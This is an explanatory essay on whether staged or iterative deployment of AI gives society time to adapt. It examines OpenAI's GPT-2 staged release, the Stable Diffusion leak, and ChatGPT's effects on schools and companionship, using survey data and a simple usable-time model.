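# Can Staged Deployment Buy Society Time to Adapt to AI?

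## What staged deployment is and what it is meant to achieve

Staged deployment means releasing a technology in steps, each wider or more capable than the last, and deciding after each step whether to continue. Regulators license some medicines this way, and California has used the same approach to allow driverless taxis on its roads. In artificial intelligence, the practice began in 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released a language model named GPT-2 in stages. AI companies now say that staged deployment teaches them things about a system that no laboratory test would have shown, and gives everyone else time to adjust. Critics reply that the steps mainly get people used to a technology, so that by the time its faults appear, nobody can withdraw it.

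Staged deployment, in the strict sense, means that a small group of testers tries a model first and the developer reviews the results before giving more people access. The term is often also used for a looser idea, iterative deployment, in which AI companies release each successive model to the public and learn from its use before releasing the next. Nolan (2025) noted in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI's 2025 statement of its safety philosophy did not use the term "staged deployment", although it did allow for restricted releases of riskier models. Iterative deployment counts as staged only if what happens with one model can change the company's decision about releasing the next.

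### What a stage can limit

A stage is one step of a release, and the developer or regulator can restrict it in several ways. The most obvious is to hold back the stronger model. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes staged release as releasing incrementally larger and more powerful versions, with time in between to see how people use each one and to weigh the risks of the next. A developer can also keep the model the same and expand access from employees to vetted researchers to paying customers. It can hold back features, for instance by letting a model answer questions months before letting it send email or spend money. A regulator can limit where a system operates, for example by issuing a permit that confines driverless taxis to part of one city.

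With AI, the form of access matters too, because it determines what the developer can take back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes the researcher Irene Solaiman's gradient of access options, which runs from fully closed systems through hosted access to downloadable weights and full openness, with the developer giving up some control at each point. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed moving along such a gradient in stages, releasing the research paper and the architecture first, then hosted access, and the weights only once people understand the system's safety better. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor use, enforce rules and cut people off, an arrangement that Toby Shevlane named structured access. The developer loses these controls with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters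 anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall it.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI argued for iterative deployment in a 2023 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Its argument has three premises, some of which could be true even if others are false.

One premise is that real-world use reveals effects that testing misses. OpenAI pointed out that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. It wanted to learn from weaker systems so that it would never have only one chance to get things right. This is the easiest premise to accept, since no test team can list in advance everything that millions of people will try. But a stage can only reveal effects that appear at its scale and within its duration, and only if somebody is looking for them.

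The next premise is that people adjust better to gradual change. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. This claim is about legislatures, schools and employers, which OpenAI does not control, and the company did not estimate how long any of them would need.

The remaining premise is that the stakes are low early on, so mistakes do little harm and society can work out what it wants before they do a lot. This premise holds only for a limited time. OpenAI conceded that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and said it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". It listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides. But it did not supply a stopping rule, a condition set in advance that ends,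 reverses or holds back a release.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* restated the argument and made explicit that much of it depends on the assumption that progress is continuous. The company reasoned that if AGI arrived in a sudden leap, the only way to practice for it would be to treat today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. But if AGI is one more point in a series of systems, it argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

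I think it is fair to call continuity the crux here, because lessons carry over only between systems that resemble each other.

 

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's models would always differ so little. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the strategy for the models of 2025 but expected jumps at which existing precautions stop working. He thought iterative deployment was great only if the developer used it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". For riskier models, it mentioned limiting access to trusted users or constrained environments, the kinds of limit that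 a stage in the strict sense imposes.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a different complaint on X, as Nolan reported. He said the 2025 text seemed to set up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify holding back: "otherwise, just keep shipping". If he is right, the default is to proceed to the next stage, and only overwhelming evidence of danger from the current stage would change that.

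OpenAI's position has kept changing. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) distinguished a future in which AI spreads like earlier technologies, giving people a chance to adapt, from one in which superintelligence spreads too fast for people to adapt or for typical regulation to do much. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), still called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out, and wrote that society and technology evolve together "and that requires time". On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. This position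 is closer to a stopping rule than anything in the 2023 essay.

### Normalisation and Collingridge's dilemma

The rival thesis is that staged release works mainly by normalisation, in which a technology becomes accepted or entrenched because it is in use, whatever the evidence about its merits. Its best-known theoretical basis is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. Society can still control a technology early on but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

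The process that reveals a technology's effects also reduces society's control over it, so acting at some midpoint does not avoid the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. A trial with 200 users is easy to cancel but may show nothing about labour markets or loneliness. Releasing the product to 200 million users will show much more, but by then many of them will have built their work around it.

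Collingridge also described how using a technology can create its own justification. In his energy planning example, which Genus and Stirling recount, planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand grows and the forecast looks correct. Competition makes the problem worse because rivals concentrate on perfecting the established technology and stop exploring alternatives. Experts also make it worse when they avoid criticism of a technology to which they are already committed.

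His remedy was incremental decision-making. Society should favour decisions whose mistakes it can discover quickly and undo cheaply, and be wary of technologies that need huge units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure. This sounds much like OpenAI's proposal. Both sides favour small steps, but they disagree about whether anyone can reverse them.

### Delay and warning

Seger and colleagues suggest that staged release may give societies both "time and notice" to harden vulnerable systems, though a release can provide one without the other.

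Restricting a release to selected users can delay the date on which everyone has a capability. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this for software security, where a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides a better AI model on the same day doesn't remove the attacker's advantage, and neither does withholding it from both. Giving it to defenders first gives them a temporary advantage. The paper takes its capability estimates from a panel of language models, so its qualitative findings deserve more trust than its numbers.

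Releasing a weak version to the public early shows both the public and competitors what is coming, but it doesn't delay anything. Mowshowitz described ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that massively increased spending on AI. If he is right, the release that gave people warning also sped up the race.

Even real restrictions delay some people more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or an organised criminal group may steal a restricted model, copy its behaviour through a hosted service, or use a comparable foreign one. Ordinary defenders often have none of these options. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives them an advantage in access. It may still be the better policy, because it keeps the capability from casual misusers.

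Some restrictions last only days. Seger and colleagues give two examples. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that clones artistic styles, and one person reproduced it in 11 days. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model only with approved researchers, and the weights leaked within about a week.

### What people do with the time

Adaptation is any change in law, institutions, infrastructure or habits that reduces a technology's harm or makes better use of it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) focuses on reducing harm. It traces a chain from a capability's development, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. Staged release acts on diffusion, while adaptation acts on later steps in the chain, on the assumption that the capability will spread anyway.

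They divide adaptation into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm, and illustrate all three with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one victim. A company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the messages and by restricting access to sensitive files. To remedy a theft, it can plant false documents among the real ones in advance, so that buyers cannot rely on what was stolen.

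To adapt to AI, society has to work through a cycle of identifying and assessing risks, finding and comparing possible responses, implementing the chosen ones, and measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades even after people widely understood its consequences. Institutions may lack money or technical skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time, but they do so in a single sentence and give no figure.

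### The usable-time test

A figure is what the argument needs, and simple arithmetic supplies the form of one. Stage length is how long the restriction lasts. Lead time is how long it takes until the same capability is available from someone else without the restrictions. Adaptation time is how long a given adaptation takes from the moment somebody notices the need. Then:

usable time = the shorter of stage length and lead time − the delay before anyone notices the need

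The stage buys enough time if the usable time is at least the adaptation time.

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a model that can imitate any voice from a few seconds of recording, and for 12 months it offers the model only to vetted film studios. A rival publishes an equivalent open-weight model after 9 months. Banks that identify telephone customers by voice notice the problem after 2 months and need 10 more to replace their systems. They have only 9 − 2 = 7 months, which is 3 too few. Extending the restricted period to two years would not help, because the rival would still release its model at 9 months. Warning the banks on the first day would give them 9 months, still one too few. But they would have enough time for a quicker defence, such as calling customers back on a registered number, if they could set it up within 3 months. The same staged release can therefore allow enough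 time for some adaptations but not others.

Now suppose the company instead gives everyone a crude version, 15 months before the convincing one. The rival would have had a convincing model after 14 months, but the publicity leads it to work faster and it finishes in 8. The banks take 6 months to realise that a better version will threaten them. That leaves them 8 − 6 = 2 usable months before the rival's model arrives, and their new systems are ready at month 16, after 8 months of exposure. Without the crude version, they would have noticed the threat only at month 14 and stayed exposed for 10 months. The early release reduced their exposure by only 2 months, and it brought the danger forward by 6.

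Commey gives a probabilistic version of almost the same condition: selected defenders must finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, with both waiting times random and exponentially distributed, the chance of success is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

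Commey assumes a baseline λ of 0.95 a year, which means adversaries need a little over a year on average. If defenders also need a year on average, a six-month window succeeds about 32% of the time, a one-year window 44%, and a window that never closes only 51%. Past a certain point, extending the restriction adds very little, and speeding up defenders helps more. The exponential form probably overstates the success rates of short windows, because it allows some chance that defenders finish a year's work in a week.

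### Three questions for any staged release

Information from a deployment stage counts as something learned if it could have changed the next decision, which is roughly what decision theorists mean by the value of information. For example, a company may learn a lot about demand from a million satisfied users without learning anything about the harm that worried people.

The developer's own fixes matter, but the claim that staged deployment buys time is about whether the rest of society adapts. Evidence for it has to be a concrete change, such as a new law, a patched system or a revised examination, with a date that can be compared with the length of the stage.

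A release can be reversed only if someone has the technical means to withdraw the product and the authority to use them, and if users will accept the withdrawal. A company can switch off a hosted model in an afternoon, but its customers may force it to restore the model a day later.

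## GPT-2 in 2019, the first language model released in stages

GPT-2 was a model that could write several coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. The model was weak by later standards. About half of its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

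OpenAI did not mention any later stages in its February announcement. It called its decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger model. It said it wanted to give people time to assess the models and discuss their implications, and to evaluate the effects of each stage. The full schedule, by number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), was as follows.

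| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Four research groups studied the larger models before their public release. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) summarizes the model-sharing contract. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and show OpenAI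 any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, though only on safety grounds. This gave the developer a veto over evidence about its own product, but Middlebury still published findings that were not reassuring.

### What the stages revealed

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the study that OpenAI cited most. They used stories that GPT-2 had written from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the better stories. For each of the three larger models, 200 online workers read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a ten-point scale, credibility averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

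The last difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote in November that such a small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The full model also produced more of the best stories, which are the ones a propagandist would use if able to choose among outputs. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the next size down.

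Comparing each model only to the one already public is also a problem, because a developer can reach any level of risk this way if the steps are small enough. Credibility rose more in the earlier step, from 355 million to 774 million parameters, but Kreps and McCain's report on it is dated October, after the 774-million model was out. In August, OpenAI had an earlier Cornell result, in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. People had selected the samples in that study. OpenAI wrote that findings like this made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models" in the same post in which it released the 774-million model.

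The work on detection was more informative. OpenAI's simple detector, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, correctly classified 88% of texts when the fakes came from the smallest model but only 74% when they came from the largest. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. By November, the company had a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text, though accuracy fell below 90% on passages shorter than about 70 words.

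Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website. Suppose machines write 1% of the posts on a forum, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI estimated in August that a deployed detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the detector would wrongly flag only about 10 of the human posts.

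Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on a larger model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but detectors trained on a smaller model's text did worse on text from larger ones. Defenders who practise on the weakest version in a staged release may therefore not be ready for the next. OpenAI partly solved this problem in May by publishing sample texts from all four model sizes, which let defenders study the largest model's output six months before OpenAI released the model itself.

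Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. Each version used the vocabulary of its sources and wrote propaganda that mostly fit their ideology. An existing detector, built for a similar model called Grover, missed most of the generated text but almost never flagged human writing as machine-written. The researchers thought it could still help an analyst, because flags on even one or two per cent of an account's posts would be grounds for suspicion.

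OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public forums where people had previously organized disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing the model, mostly prompted by the February publicity, from people who seemed to know little about machine learning. This talk had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues reported no sign of anyone writing code for such a campaign. But they acknowledged that they could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminals, the groups best able to use the model. OpenAI may also have been looking for the wrong kinds of misuse, because after two years of giving developers access to later models, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

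In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change its release plan, but it did not say which findings or how much misuse. By November, it knew that readers found the text convincing, that extremists could adapt the model and that detection was inadequate. It released the full model anyway, citing the small gain in credibility over the previous version and the absence of visible misuse. That may well have been the right decision, but without a stopping rule it is hard to tell which results would have changed it.

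### The replication

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2. They had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets they tried.

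The students also drew heavily on published work. OpenAI had explained in its paper how it assembled its training data, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the students did the same. They adapted the code for Grover, whose developers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had also held back their larger models. Withholding the finished model did little to stop people who knew the method from building a similar one.

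The lead time was therefore about six months from the February announcement, while OpenAI's restriction on the full model lasted almost nine. For more than two months before it ended, the restriction protected nobody from a model of that size, because anyone could download the students' version. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the AI community a complete test case.

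The six-month lead time applies to the general public. Well-funded organizations needed less time, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Most of these groups did not publish a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had planned to release a replica, changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Persuasion probably accounted for some of the six months, but it worked only as long as every capable group agreed to hold back, and OpenAI had little idea how many such groups there were. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the announcement, the company did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems, and was largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going.

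Gokaslan and Cohen argued that releasing their model would help defenders. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own text. OpenAI's results contradict the claim about detection. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text but outperformed a GPT-2 model of equal capacity at detection. The detector needed examples of GPT-2's writing, which had been public since May. Cohen's argument was stronger for versions that somebody had trained further, like Middlebury's, because researchers needed the model itself to make them.

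### Stable Diffusion in 2022

A leak can end a stage much faster than a replication can. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers first and to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). That is less than the four weeks OpenAI gave its GPT-2 partners before their first update was due.

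Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 before moving to the AI company Hugging Face, concluded that developers need to prevent leaks during a staged release. She noted that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years. That report had already identified a trade-off in adding partners, since each one can study the model but could also leak it. OpenAI had limited the number of partners to four.

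### Who used the nine months

Solaiman and colleagues hoped the delay would give researchers time to reduce the risks and the public time to become a little more suspicious of what it read. Researchers, including Facebook's AI laboratory, used the time to study detection. One academic group built GLTR, a tool that highlights improbable words, which raised untrained people's detection rate for machine-written text from 54% to 72%. Hugging Face and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs held back larger models of their own. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, started a project on when researchers should publish, but had not published its results by November.

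There is much less to report outside the field. OpenAI testified before Congress about synthetic media and spoke with companies that disinformation campaigns might target. In February, it had urged governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. Its August timeline of events since then lists no government that did so, no new law, and no changed policy at a social media company. The November report, published three years before ChatGPT, suggested that online platforms might need to record details such as how long a text took to write, and gave the education system as an example of where this would matter.

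The public doesn't seem to have adapted much either. In the Cornell survey, reported in October after eight months of publicity, some readers suspected that the stories were fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written them. The sample was better educated than the American population as a whole. The survey didn't measure suspicion before the release, so it can't show whether suspicion had changed, but it suggests that the public still had much adapting to do.

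Part of the reason may be that the warning was hard to believe. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that many academic language researchers thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. EFF, the American digital rights group, criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. After OpenAI released the full model on 5 November and no disaster followed, the press could treat the episode as a joke, as The Next Web did in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

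### The dispute over the lesson

In 2025, OpenAI said it had been cautious with GPT-2 because it then held a "discontinuous" view, in which AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. It said it had since replaced that view with a "continuous" one, and presented iterative deployment as part of the new view.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and was the second author of the 2019 report, rejected this history. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Nolan reported him as saying that "none of it" had depended on a discontinuous view of AGI. Brundage also said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time for its caution.

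The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In February, OpenAI justified its decision by listing ordinary misuses of a text generator, and did not mention a leap to AGI. In May, it said its purpose was to evaluate the effects of each stage, which is close to what it now calls iterative deployment. But the company's later account also has some support. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that anyone hoping to build AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. GPT-2 was therefore partly practice, but a company can also practice for gradual progress, so wanting practice does not show that OpenAI expected a leap.

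Mowshowitz argued that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew in February 2019 what the full model would do. The point of going step by step, he said, was to test whether it was harmful "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". This is a good defence of the decision to wait, but it overstates how much control OpenAI had. OpenAI put downloadable weights on the internet at each stage and could not have recalled them. It could only withhold the next size, and after the students' replica appeared in August, even that was largely symbolic.

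Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. It did, though later developers mostly copied the restriction and not the eventual full release. Solaiman found that limiting or closing access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies, which also had commercial reasons to keep them closed. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for another open language model, calling it "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

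## ChatGPT after 2022: schools, companionship and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to anyone who opened a free account. Software developers had been using similar models since 2020, but most people had no gradual introduction to them. This was iterative deployment with no restricted first stage, so schools and everyone else had only 15 weeks to adapt before OpenAI released the next model, GPT-4.

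People noticed two of ChatGPT's effects at very different speeds. Students began handing in essays the chatbot had written, and teachers saw the problem within weeks. Other users came to rely on it for company or for help in a crisis, but almost nobody outside OpenAI could see how many.

### The first school year

Schools were unprepared, although OpenAI's GPT-2 report had mentioned education three years earlier. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City did the same that month at schools' request, a spokeswoman told Government Technology. When the city's education department confirmed the block in January, it cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed.

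Chalkbeat pointed out that the block covered only the department's own devices and networks. Students could still use ChatGPT for homework at home, but the city had removed it from school, where a teacher could have watched them use it.

New York reversed its decision in May 2023. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, the schools chancellor, David Banks, promised to embrace the technology. Education Week (2023) quoted him as saying that "knee-jerk fear" had led people to overlook how it could help students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where understanding it was crucial. The second reason is close to normalisation, since it would hold even if ChatGPT were bad for learning. That October the city announced an AI Policy Lab, which would be the hub of a network of about 15 districts. Klein (2023), in *180 Degree Turn*, reported that the head of an association of school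 technology officials asked a group of Californian administrators whether they already had AI policies. Few raised their hands, but nearly all did when he asked who was considering one.

Many teachers turned to detection software in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector only had to recognise text from one known model. The one it released in January 2023 had to cover many models, and by OpenAI's own figures it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If ChatGPT had written 200 of 1,000 essays, this detector would have caught 52 of them and wrongly flagged 72 essays by honest students. OpenAI withdrew it after six months for low accuracy. Companies selling detectors claimed better results, but Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of essays by non-native speakers of English. By 2025,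 half of students worried about false accusations of cheating, according to RAND survey data in eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026).

### How long schools took to write rules and train teachers

RAND, an American research organization, began surveying schools about AI in the autumn of 2023. Only 5% of districts then had a policy on students' use of AI, and 31% were drafting one, according to *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, an article from the California School Boards Association. RAND found that 18% of principals had any guidance from their school or district in the 2023–24 school year. By the spring of 2025, 45% of principals reported a policy.

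Progress may then have stalled. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 principals for *AI Diffusion Gaps* between December 2025 and February 2026, and 58% said they had no written policy on generative AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the apparent fall may not be real, but there is no sign of a rise. Two states had begun requiring schools to write policies by October 2025 (Route Fifty, *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds*, 2025).

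Teachers report even less guidance than principals do. Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026) polled 545 teachers in the spring of 2026 and found that 33% knew of a formal school policy on students' use of AI. Semafor's *Teachers aren't getting formal guidance on AI, poll finds* (2026) describes another 2026 poll, by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, in which 18% of teachers had formal guidance on using AI tools across classroom tasks. Principals are probably counting some policies that their teachers don't know about.

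Teacher training in AI also fell behind schedule. Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) reported in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* that, in the autumn of 2023, 60% of districts expected to have provided this training by the following summer. A year later only 48% had, according to K-12 Dive. Heubeck (2026) describes surveys of individual teachers in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, in which the share with no training at all fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 42% in early 2026. Teachers' use of AI grew much faster. The principals in Campos and Singleton's survey recalled teachers using generative AI in about 20% of schools in June 2023 and 90% in June 2025.

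These averages combine schools that adapted at very different speeds. In the autumn of 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, against 39% of high-poverty ones. Campos and Singleton found that district size explained about a third of the gap between richer and poorer public schools, and that spending per pupil explained little of the rest. A large district can write one policy for hundreds of schools. The obstacles principals complained of, such as cost and student misuse, hardly predicted which schools had done more. The best predictor was whether the principal thought AI was good for learning. So a delay of a year or two would have helped some schools far more than others, and might have done nothing where the principal wasn't interested.

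ChatGPT's early release gave schools very little usable time. They noticed the problem in perhaps a month, which left them about ten weeks before GPT-4, and three years later most still had no written policy. But individual teachers could make some changes within days, without waiting for anyone else. In the Ipsos poll, 39% said they were setting more handwritten work, and the same share said they were setting more work in class. These changes protect the exam or the essay grade, but they don't settle whether students should be practising with a chatbot at all.

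### The experiment in Turkish high schools

The best-known evidence on that question comes from a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024). In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems on it and then took an exam without notes or computers. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. Some students had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model but was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions also included correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

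During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as that group. The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains that these students had relied on it for solutions and had not learned the underlying concepts well enough.

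On practice scores alone, both tools would have looked like a great success. A developer that learns from use sees mostly this kind of data, because students aren't logged in when they take a written exam.

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the tutor's safeguards reduced the harm but were not shown to help students learn more than they would have without AI. Other experiments have found gains. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, and then took a test without it. Those who had AI for the first part scored higher, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it do the writing. The findings are fairly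 consistent if the harm comes from skipping the work, but these students were older and their task was quite different from algebra practice.

Bastani and colleagues posted their paper in July 2024, almost 20 months after ChatGPT's release. It appeared in a journal in mid-2025, around the time teachers in 90% of American schools were using AI. The evidence is still thin. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford report, cites a review in which only 20 of more than 800 papers were high-quality causal studies, and none of those 20 were on tools for students in American schools.

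The delay was avoidable, because the experiment needed only one term and about a thousand students. A developer could have paid for a similar one before a mass release, and the teachers who complained in December 2022 had already said what it should look for. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, much as GPT Tutor did. Students can turn it off, which those in the experiment could not do.

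### The moratoriums of 2026

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted AI again. New York had proposed guidelines in March that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers, but withdrew them after a backlash. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles barred all of its estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year, on the day New York announced its own rules.

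New York City, as the customer, designed its own staged deployment of AI in schools. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) sets out a one-year moratorium on AI tools for nearly 600,000 students through eighth grade. Up to 50,000 high school students may join teacher-supervised pilots, in at most five classes per school. One of the five programs, a mathematics coach, is limited to 20 minutes a week. A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will assess the results and recommend what to do next.

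This policy has more elements of a staged release than anything OpenAI did with ChatGPT, including limits on who may use the tools and a scheduled decision, but it lacks a stopping rule. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of teachers, students and parents that campaigned for the pause, complains that the city has no metrics for evaluating the tools. Like the 2023 block, the policy also doesn't cover students' phones at home. Nationally, the share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026).

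Even so, the moratoriums count against the strong form of the normalisation thesis, that a technology can no longer be restricted once it is widely used. Nearly four years of use had created habits, but also an organized opposition. Mills Rodrigo expects that opposition to resist any attempt to lift the restrictions as quickly as they were lifted in 2023.

### What OpenAI could see about companionship

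Teachers could compare a suspicious essay with the student's earlier work, but only the user and the company that stored the conversation could make a similar check on a private exchange with ChatGPT.

OpenAI had some early warning that users might become attached to GPT-4o, which it made ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. The model could hold spoken conversations in a humanlike voice. In its safety report on GPT-4o that August, OpenAI wrote that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, and that the subject needed longer study.

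In March 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a randomized trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end.

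That last result is a correlation. The researchers did not control how long people talked, so lonelier people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it could show which kind of ChatGPT was worse but not whether using ChatGPT at all was bad for people.

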